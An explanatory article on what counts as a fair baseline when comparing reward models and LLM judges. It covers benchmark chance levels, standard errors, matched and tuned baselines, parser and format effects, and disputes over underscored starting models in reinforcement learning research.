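# What counts as a fair baseline when comparing reward models

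## Reward models, LLM judges and the job of a baseline

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another model. Developers of language models use these scores as a training signal and to choose among several answers to the same question. A paper that proposes a new reward model has to show that it outperforms some alternative, called the baseline. Authors, reviewers and outside critics disagree about whether the baseline should be the same model before its training, a general chatbot instructed to act as a judge, an older reward model, or a rival with an equal computing budget.

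### What the scores are for

The training use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers rely on it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure. People read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then copy a language model and train the copy on many such pairs to predict which answer a person would choose. This copy is the reward model, and the checkpoint it starts from is called its backbone. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

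In best-of-N selection, an unchanged policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. A larger N makes the pool more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer with a high score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this second effect for many reward models on a set of coding problems as N rose towards 32. Developers also use reward models to filter training data (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

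### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference matters: as Nathan Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. For a training pair with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss is

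L = −log σ(r_c − r_r),

and training lowers its average over all the pairs.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports real scores that illustrate the formula. One public reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.66 to a longer account that wrongly replaced superposition with quantum entanglement. With a gap of −0.18, the formula gives the correct answer a 45.5% chance of winning, and the loss on the pair is 0.79. The loss would be 0.69 at a gap of zero and only 0.05 at a gap of +3, so training on this pair would raise the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one's.

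Benchmark accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the model picks the labelled winner, ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. When the wrong account differed from the correct one by a single word, it scored 4.47, which was 0.01 below the correct one, and the pair still counts as a success.

### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

| | Input | Output | Training for the task |
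|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one response | One number | Yes, on preferences or ratings |
| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more responses, often two | A written judgement that ends in a score or preference | Yes |
| LLM judge | The same, plus instructions on how to judge | A written verdict | None |

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a number. It is fast because it generates no text. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, considered it the only kind fast enough for common use inside reinforcement learning. Generative reward models and LLM judges both generate text before giving a verdict, and they can look identical in use, but a generative reward model has been trained to judge, while an LLM judge is a general model with a prompt.

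The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" as another name for prompting a judge, and Zhong and colleagues put general and specialised judges into one generative class. This is unhelpful when choosing a baseline, because the dispute is often about whether the comparator has had any training.

LLM judges that compare two answers side by side are prone to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Scalar reward models avoid this because they score each answer alone. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is worst when the two answers are close in quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. With ties ruled out, swapping the order reversed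 the verdict on 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The bias also varies in direction and strength. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on one set of summaries, of which 794 favoured the second answer and only one favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142, of which 68 favoured one position and 38 the other.

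### Five benchmarks and their chance levels

RewardBench came first, with 2,985 prompts that Lambert and colleagues assembled mostly from existing datasets and divided into four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. The best score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December, and Zhilin Wang suspects that the labels themselves are about 95% accurate.

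In many earlier test sets, a strong model wrote the good answer and a weak model wrote the bad one, so a reward model could pick the better answer by its style. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers to most of the 1,327 prompts, then made a short, a long and a long formatted version of each answer. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, a leading reward model at the time got only 46.6% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

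*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers, of which 154 test knowledge and the rest test reasoning, mathematics and coding. To build it, Tan and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on hard questions with checkable answers and kept those it got right only some of the time. To deal with position bias, they ran every LLM judge on both orders of each pair and counted contradictory verdicts as errors, whereas scalar models scored each answer once. A random scalar score is therefore right on 50% of pairs, but a judge that guesses independently in each order is right both times on only 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Tan and colleagues describe nearly all the fine-tuned judges they tested as well below the random baseline, but several scored 35% to 40%, which is above the 25% expected from independent guessing.

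Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) combines 16,038 human votes between pairs of answers from the Chatbot Arena website with 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled answers that a program or answer key can mark right or wrong. Chance is 50% on the pairs, and in best-of-N selection it is the share of correct answers in the pool. Frick and colleagues also included a deliberately crude comparator that uses only answer length, which averaged 46% on pairs drawn from the answers marked right or wrong.

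*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer among four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. The exception is Ties, a small section with several right answers per question and its own scoring formula. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each group of four answers into three pairwise comparisons, which raises chance accuracy back to 50%, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary RewardBench 2 scores.

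The 2024 benchmarks are no longer useful for testing the strongest models. OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 81% on JudgeBench with its reasoning effort set high. Papers from 2026 still use them, however. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RM-Bench and JudgeBench, among other tests. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and the LLM judges in its main table (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) also date from 2024.

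### What a baseline estimates

A score on any of these benchmarks means little on its own. It needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the proposed change. What makes that estimate fair depends on the paper's claim, but the definition already separates good comparators from poor ones, because a reader has to identify the change to apply it. Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results after training is a separate question.

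Chen and colleagues train models that write a list of criteria, judge two answers on each criterion, and then name a winner. They propose rewarding the intermediate judgements during training as well as the final choice. In their main table, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 81.5 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, against 79.6 for GPT-4o. That lead is useful to someone deciding which judge to run, but it doesn't show what the extra supervision added, because GPT-4o also differs in size, training data and nearly everything else. A smaller table gives a much closer estimate. On HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons, a version trained on the final choice alone got 74.9% right and the full method got 76.7%, a gain of 1.8 points. The version trained on the final choice alone is a matched baseline, meaning that it shares every ingredient with the full method except the one under test.

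A baseline can share a reward model's backbone and still be scored under a different rule. On JudgeBench, a scalar reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge scored 40.9%. Tan and colleagues cite this gap as evidence for training specialised verifiers. Training surely accounts for part of the 21 points, but the prompted judge also had to give the same verdict with the responses in both orders. The scalar model did not, so the gap also reflects the judge's stricter scoring rule.

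### How much of a gap is noise

Even a perfectly matched baseline gives only an estimate, because a benchmark is a finite sample of the questions its makers could have included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 95% accuracy on 3,000 items, roughly a top score on RewardBench, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 3,000), or 0.4 percentage points. At 70% accuracy on the 154 knowledge items of JudgeBench, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 154), or 3.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true JudgeBench accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 77%.

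Two models being compared normally answer the same questions, and both tend to fail on the hard ones. A paired comparison takes the difference between their scores on each question, so difficulty common to both models cancels. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Suppose model A gets 108 of the 154 items right and model B gets 116, a lead of 5.2 points. The unpaired standard error is 5.1 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But if the models disagree on just 12 items, and B is right on 10 of them, the paired standard error is 2.2 points. The lead is 2.4 times that, above the conventional threshold of 1.96. If they disagree on 60 items, and B is right on 34, the paired standard error is 5.0 points and the lead is again unconvincing. Both cases produce the same two accuracies, so readers need the item-level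 results to tell them apart.

When those results are unavailable, a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) is that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The rule comes from tests of right and wrong answers, and how well it applies to judging is an open question. Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's sampled output. On a 164-item coding test at 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance and a paired one needs 8. Averaging repeated runs in the paired comparison lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

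Repeated runs matter for judges that generate text, because their output can vary from run to run, while a scalar model normally returns the same number each time. Lambert mentions a common shortcut, setting the sampling temperature to zero so that the judge always produces its most likely text. Miller advises against this because it can shift the average score and can stop averaging from removing noise that it otherwise would have removed.

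All these formulas assume independent items, but reward benchmarks often break this assumption. *RM-OPD* counts 10,782 samples from RM-Bench, but they come from 1,198 prompts with nine comparisons each. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points if every comparison is independent and 1.3 points if all nine for a prompt succeed or fail together. The true error is somewhere in between, and computing it over whole prompts accounts for the dependence. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

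The correction can determine whether a paper's main result is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues' model averages 81.5, which is 0.9 points above the best scalar model in their table. The section sizes of the two benchmarks and Sida Wang's rule of thumb give a standard error for that lead of about 0.4 points if RM-Bench's nine comparisons are independent, and about 0.8 if they are perfectly correlated. The lead is significant only if the comparisons are independent or close to it.

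## What "fair" means depends on the claim

Chen and colleagues compared their model with GPT-4o and with a version of itself trained on the final choice alone. Both comparisons are fair, but they support different claims. Researchers who publish reward models usually want to show at least one of three things. The first is that the model is the best available, so someone who needs a judge today should pick it. The second is that the method causes an improvement, so other developers who adopt it should expect a gain. The third is that training was worth its cost, meaning that a developer who only wrote a prompt for an existing model would have ended up with a worse judge.

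### Why the three claims come apart

A better model is not enough to show that the method behind it is better, because training involves chance. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same neural network 100,000 times on each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the random seed, and treated half of the runs as if they came from a rival method. At a 5% significance threshold, two identical methods should differ significantly at most 5% of the time. Comparing single runs produced significant differences in 11% to 34% of cases, depending on the task. Comparing the best of 50 runs, chosen on separate development data, only lowered this to between 9% and 29%.

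The significance test worked, since one set of trained weights probably was better than the other, but it is a mistake to credit the approach for the difference. Standard errors computed from benchmark items treat the weights as fixed, so they miss the variation between training runs. Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each approach several times and comparing the distributions of scores.

The claim that training is worth its cost can fail even when training works. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives written judging criteria from preference data and gives them to a judge whose weights stay frozen. It reports that a Qwen3-8B judge scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2 with these criteria, 6.5 points higher than without them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model of the same size, scored 78.2%. The trained model was therefore about 4 points better than the judge without the criteria, but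 nearly 3 points worse than the judge with them.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests the same claim on policies instead of benchmark items. It compares policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, used either off the shelf or after reward-model training, and rates them on an Elo scale, where higher is better. When the judges answered without reasoning first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 961, against 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. With judges that reason first, reward-model training would therefore seem worthwhile to a developer who stopped at the peak but not to one who ran to step 460.

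### Four kinds of fairness

A matched baseline shares training inputs, such as the base model and data, with the model it is compared to. For example, *RRC* (2026) compares a scalar and a generative reward model, both trained from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same preference dataset, so better data can't explain a difference in their ranking accuracy.

Equal tuning effort means both methods get the same search over prompts, learning rates and other settings, and a baseline that gets less is under-tuned. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends that a baseline ideally receive the same attention as an extensively tuned method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises giving baselines at least as much care and compute, and reporting the budget, such as 30 validation runs for every algorithm.

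A compute-matched baseline may use as much computation per judgement as the reward model it is compared with. Matching computation matters most for judges that generate text, because a developer can sample several judgements and take a majority vote, using several times the computation.

The best available rival is the strongest alternative that a reader could use, whatever its backbone, data or origin. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that authors typically cherry-pick rivals unless the field has an obvious leader.

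| Claim | Fairness it needs | Suitable comparator |
|---|---|---|
| This model is the best available | Best available rival, at a cost the reader can afford | The strongest existing judge, reward model or specialised metric |
| This method causes an improvement | Same ingredients and same tuning effort | The same backbone and data, trained without the method |
| Training was worth its cost over prompting | Same tuning effort and same cost per judgement | The untrained judge with a tuned prompt and equal votes |

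One results table can support more than one claim. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares its models with prompted judges, scalar reward models and other generative models trained from the same backbones. Its method beat the generative models that shared its backbone. But scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the generative models improved much more with size. A method can therefore improve on others of its kind at a size where a different kind of model would still be the better choice for a reader.

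### An invented example

All the scores below are invented. They describe a hypothetical paper that proposes a new way to train a generative reward model.

| System | One judgement | Majority of 16 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, first-draft prompt | 70 | not run |
| Untrained judge, tuned prompt | 76 | 80 |
| Scalar reward model, same backbone and data | 78 | no change |
| Proposed generative reward model | 81 | 83 |

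The gain reported in the abstract is 13 points, from 70 to 83. In the table, tuning the prompt adds 6 points (70 to 76), ordinary reward-model training adds 2 (76 to 78), the new method adds 3 (78 to 81) and voting adds 2 (81 to 83). The method accounts for less than a quarter of the gain, and even those 3 points may overstate its effect. The scalar model lacks the new method and also writes no text, so a strict test would need a generative model trained in the usual way.

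How the gain splits between training and voting also depends on which is added first. With one judgement each, the proposed model leads the tuned but untrained judge by 5 points (81 against 76). With 16 votes each, it leads by 3 (83 against 80). Voting adds 4 points for the judge but only 2 for the trained model, so training and voting together add 2 points less than the sum of their separate gains (83 − 81 − 80 + 76 = −2). This may be because they remove some of the same errors, so whichever comes second has fewer left to remove.

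Accountants of bank forecasts have the same difficulty. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that replacing inputs one by one always accounts for the whole gap, but that the sequence can materially change the share of each input. Its remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every possible order. For k factors, with v(S) as the score when only the factors in set S are present, the share of factor i is

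φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Starting from the tuned judge at 76, with training and voting as the two factors, training gets (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 points and voting gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. These add up to the full 7.

Averaging avoids choosing an arbitrary order, but it requires a score for every combination of factors. Adding prompt tuning as a third factor would require eight scores, including one for 16 votes with the first-draft prompt. Few readers need the average anyway. For example, a developer who plans to use 16 votes needs to know that training adds 3 points at that setting, and an average of 4 would mislead them.

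*OpenRubrics* (2025) reports a real case with a similar structure. Qwen-3-8B, prompted to write criteria and judge by them, averaged 57.7 over a set of benchmarks. The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1, a gain of 12.4 points, and a majority of five votes added another 2.9, bringing it to 73.0. Training clearly matters here, unless a better prompt would have recovered much of the 12.4 points. Voting changes the result of the comparison with RM-R1-14B, a larger generative reward model that scored 71.7. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scores lower than RM-R1-14B with one judgement but higher with five votes.

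### Identical settings can favour one side

Giving every system the same prompt and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which developers fix before training) may favor the proposed method over its rivals, because developers often choose those settings while working on that method. Equal tuning effort will usually lead to different settings for each system, so a comparison usually can't equalize both settings and effort.

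The clearest evidence comes from optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Papers proposing alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer, have often claimed to train up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made it twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimizers. Even closely related optimizers needed different settings. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Once every optimizer had its own tuned settings, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

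Even carefully tuned comparisons disagreed. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon, which did well in tests by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text per weight update, which each team chose to fit its hardware. Each comparison may be fair for a developer whose hardware is similar to that team's.

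Shared prompts cause the same problem for language models. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reran one leaderboard of 12 models under 26 combinations of prompt template, answer order and scoring rule. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 of them, Qwen3 14B in eight, and two other models in one each. One of those two, Mixtral 8x7B, ranked eleventh under the reference settings. Within each run, all the models had the same settings, so an evaluator could have ranked any of the four first without treating any model differently.

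Letting each developer choose a prompt is no safer if only one of them tries hard. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this with embedding models, which turn text into numerical vectors. When one model got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, the rankings changed noticeably. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) concludes that evaluators should tune a prompt for each model before ranking them, though how much to tune the prompt for an LLM judge is a separate dispute.

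The best available rival will rarely share the proposed model's backbone and data, so one baseline can seldom support both the claim about the model and the claim about the method. When a prompted judge is compared with a trained model, "same tuning effort" could mean the same number of trials or the same computing budget. A prompt trial needs only a validation run, while a training trial needs a whole new model, so an equal budget would give the prompted judge many more trials. For a claim about cost, the equal budget seems the better reading.

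### Rivals from a neighbouring field

Researchers can only compare a reward model with alternatives they know about. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward-model researchers leave out evaluation metrics, the specialised models that translation and summarisation researchers have long built to score text. Both kinds of model rate outputs, but in an analysis of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total.

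Gehrmann supports the charge with two experiments. One uses *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests reward models in 23 languages. In its hard translation section, a model has to pick the better of two similar translations. Gureja and colleagues tested 25 models and concluded that the hard cases need more sophisticated mechanisms, but they did not include a translation metric. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, and compared it with the two models that did best on the section overall.

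| Accuracy on hard pairs (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi wins only on translation into Chinese, nearly ties for first on translation into German, and does badly on both directions into English. Its average is 68, against 72 for GPT-4o. The win is also fragile, because each direction has only 100 hard pairs. The standard error of a score near 80% is 4 points, and by Sida Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of the 6-point lead is about the same. The comparison also used the two best models overall, which left out stronger rivals on translation into Chinese. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B both score 85 there in Gureja and colleagues' results, which cuts the lead to one point. Gehrmann's experiment therefore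 doesn't show that metrics are better, only that a metric at most a sixteenth the size of any of these rivals can match them on part of a benchmark built for them. That is enough to make its absence a real gap.

In the other experiment, Gehrmann tested reward-modelling techniques on a metrics benchmark, *SEAHORSE* (2023), which contains human ratings of 96,000 summaries in six languages. Gehrmann gave several LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the human raters' instructions and asked whether the source article supported everything in the summary. The best LLM's answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained for the task.

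Gehrmann had tuned the judges' prompt format on validation data. But the winning metric was trained on SEAHORSE's own training examples, and the judges had no such training. The result supports a claim about which tool is best for this task when labelled data exist, but it is weak evidence about whether a metric is a better design than a judge. A third comparator, trained on general data about whether one sentence implies another, scored 0.43, lower than all but one of the LLMs.

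The test items also differ, because Gehrmann ran the LLMs on only 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples after one of the source datasets was unavailable. The figures for the trained metrics are identical to those that *SEAHORSE* reports for its full test set, so they appear to be copied rather than recomputed on the smaller set. The gap of 0.09 may well remain if the trained metrics are rerun on the smaller set, but we can't tell from this table.

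### Is a weak baseline harmless if the authors disclose it?

There is a reasonable case for tolerating weak baselines. If the invented paper states that the untrained judge had a first-draft prompt, a careful reader can discount the 13 points. Tuning every baseline takes time and money, which small laboratories have less of. Weak baselines can also legitimately serve as a floor, and the COSEAL guidelines recommend random baselines because they are often relevant and very simple to run.

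Disclosing a weak baseline lets readers infer the direction of the error but not its size. Readers who know about the first-draft prompt can tell that 13 points is probably too many, but not whether the right figure is 12 or 3. Only the tuned judge's score can settle that, and once readers have it, the weak baseline does little harm.

Many readers will also remember the headline and forget the caveat. Medical researchers have tested this with "spin", wording that makes a trial's results sound better than they are. In a randomised trial by Boutron and colleagues, cancer researchers read abstracts of studies that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome, either as published, with spin, or rewritten without it. According to a systematic review, *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, those who read the spun versions rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a ten-point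 scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they rated the studies 0.59 points less rigorous.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on the same abstracts. Spin raised every model's estimate of the benefit more than it raised the human experts' estimates, even for models that could reliably detect spin when asked to look for it. The models are old, and a spun medical abstract is not quite the same as a weak baseline. The effect on human experts is also small, and its interval nearly reaches zero. Still, the evidence is against assuming that disclosing a fact corrects a reader's impression.

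A caveat is also easily lost when other authors reuse the number. In relational learning, which makes predictions from linked database tables, *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) reports that copying baseline results from earlier papers is common, and its authors admit they have done it too. One copied set of results came from untuned models, and later authors compared their tuned methods with it. In the neighbouring field of graph learning, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed reported at least one result significantly worse than one already published elsewhere for the same method. Differences in set-up may explain some of these shortfalls, but someone reading only one of the papers would not have known the shortfalls existed.

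Disclosure cannot help when authors do not know that their baseline is weak. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the authors understated how well the numerical methods perform. Some may have done so knowingly, but an author with little experience of a rival method can easily run it badly and report the result in good faith.

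*Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which rechecks published gains from using language models on graph data, recommends giving low-compute baselines the same tuning budget as the new method. It also recommends marking copied numbers, and copying them only when the data splits, features and tuning match. Reward model papers could go further and put the comparison with the strong baseline in the abstract. The invented paper's abstract would then report a 3-point gain over a tuned judge with equal votes, and the 13-point gain could go in a table.

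## Is the untrained model a fair comparator?

The invented paper measured its 13-point gain against an untrained judge, which is the reward model's own backbone, prompted before any reward training. A poor prompt accounted for 6 of those points. Even with a better prompt, this comparator would still be open to objections, because the untrained judge may not write its verdict where a program can find it, and it has never seen how the benchmark's labellers decide.

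### Three things called a base model

Many papers call this comparator "the base model", but the phrase has at least three meanings. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) uses it for pretrained models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which can continue a text but have had no instruction tuning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of generative reward models that reason before they judge, uses it for any backbone, including one that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples. In the figures of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, "base" labels the untrained judges, which are Qwen3 models that already follow instructions.

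A pretrained model can be a good backbone for a reward model and still be a poor judge, because it hasn't been trained to stop after giving an answer. In Lyu's tests, almost all the outputs of the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B ran until they hit the token limit. An instruction-tuned version would usually behave better, but it has different weights, so it isn't the model that training started from.

### The argument from shared weights

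The case for the untrained judge has three premises:

1. The untrained judge and the finished reward model started from the same weights.
2. Only reward-model training changed those weights.
3. The evaluator tests both models in the same way.

If all three hold, any difference in accuracy beyond noise comes from the training. Other off-the-shelf comparators, such as GPT-4o, can't support this conclusion.

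The first premise fails for scalar reward models. Their extra layer has no useful weights before training, so the backbone can only be tested as a judge that writes text, and the comparison then mixes two kinds of model. The second premise is usually true, but "reward-model training" can include several changes at once, such as added data, reasoning written by a stronger model and a new training algorithm. A comparison with the untrained judge can only show that these changes helped as a whole.

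The third premise is the most problematic. Using the same prompt and parser (the program that finds the verdict in the text) for both models favors the reward model, because training teaches it to write in a format the parser can read, and the untrained judge gets no such training. Learning the format is a real benefit if the only alternative is to run the untrained judge as it is, since a judge with unreadable verdicts is useless in practice. But a developer can often fix the format with a more tolerant parser or one more line in the prompt, and then training shouldn't get the credit.

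### Telling a format failure from a judging failure

Suppose an evaluator counts every unreadable verdict as an error. A judge's accuracy is then

A = V × C,

where V is the share of verdicts that the parser can read and C is the accuracy on those. Training can raise A by raising either one. If the judge had instead guessed between two options whenever the parser failed, its expected accuracy would be A + (1 − V) / 2. C can mislead if reported alone, because a judge may leave the hard items unanswered.

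Reporting V, the share of items with a readable verdict, takes no extra work. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports it for 16 small off-the-shelf judges, which had to decide whether a solution was correct given the reference answer. When limited to ten tokens, Llama-3.2-1B gave a readable verdict on 94.0% of items but was right on only 43.2%. Guessing on the unreadable items would raise its accuracy to 46.1%, so nearly all of its failure comes from bad judging. Qwen3-4B gave a readable verdict every time and was right on 87.6%.

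V also depends on the parser. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports how often a judge strictly follows the requested layout and how often it gives a valid verdict in any layout. If the second figure is much higher than the first, a better parser would solve most of the problem.

Lyu scored the same stored outputs with two parsers to measure how much a parser can distort a gain. The outputs were answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects other than mathematics, given by pretrained models and by versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The format gain is the trained model's lead under the original parser minus its lead under a parser that reads an answer wherever the model states it. On 500 science questions, the trained model led by 30.6 points under a parser that reads only answers inside a LaTeX box (a typesetting command common in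 mathematics), but by only 9.8 points under Lyu's parser, which also reads answers in ordinary sentences. The lead shrank because the pretrained model had often given the right letter in a sentence, which the first parser did not count.

Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, rescoring cut the average lead from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain. When language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's parser, format's share was 77%. But on a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, its share was about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −19% to 20%. The pretrained model in that pair already used the box when asked. A correction measured on one pair therefore can't be applied to another. Lyu's models were answering questions rather than judging, but the same rescoring would work on stored verdicts.

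An evaluator can also skip the parser and compare the model's next-token probabilities for the two verdicts, such as A and B. This forces a verdict even from a pretrained model. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested the method on instruction-tuned judges of up to 8 billion parameters. On 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, three Qwen3 judges would have started their response with something other than a verdict. On those pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed which one the forced verdict favored 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its response. The forced verdict nearly always favored whichever answer came first.

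Accuracy changed much less, by under one point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. Reading probabilities is therefore a reasonable way to check whether format is lowering a judge's accuracy. But it is a poor choice under JudgeBench's two-order scoring, where it would probably make the untrained judge look worse than it is.

Few-shot examples, which are worked cases placed in the prompt, can teach a model the format without changing its weights. But when the model is a judge, the examples are labelled comparisons, which also reveal what the labellers prefer. To teach only the format, a developer could choose pairs on which any sensible reader would agree.

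The most direct control is to train the model on format alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did this by rewarding any response in which a program could find a final answer, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. With rewards for correct answers, it reached 73.6%. Training on format alone thus achieved 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained by rewarding correct answers.

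These answers were missing from the pretrained model's outputs, not just written in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues had another language model look for a correct answer anywhere in the original outputs, and it found one in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the parser's 36.0%. As many as 40% of the outputs had ended in repetition, which may have kept the model from reaching an answer, and the format reward seems to have taught it to finish. A judge can also put its verdict in the wrong place or fail to give one. A better parser helps only with misplaced verdicts, so for a judge that often gives no verdict, a version trained to produce any readable verdict is the more informative baseline.

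### Starting models scored too low in reinforcement learning

Researchers working on reasoning models argued publicly about this problem in May 2025. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers. These papers reported that reinforcement learning had greatly improved language models' reasoning, in some cases with random rewards or a single training example. Chandak and colleagues found that most of the papers gave their starting models scores well below the official or standardised results. They suggested that the causes were answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature, output length limits and a lack of few-shot examples. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated starting model.

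One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH500 from rewards for correct answers and 21.4 points from random rewards. It gave the starting model's score as about 49%, but a reproducibility study by Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. If the trained models' scores stay the same, using the higher starting score reduces the two gains to roughly 13.5 and 6 points.

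However, a better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that it could add 15 points to both models, which would leave the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally re-evaluate every model in one set-up, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not public. They then defended a narrower point, that if different inference settings can raise the starting model's score, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning has improved reasoning. The commenter came to think that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, but not that they were probably wrong. This seems right given what anyone could check at the time.

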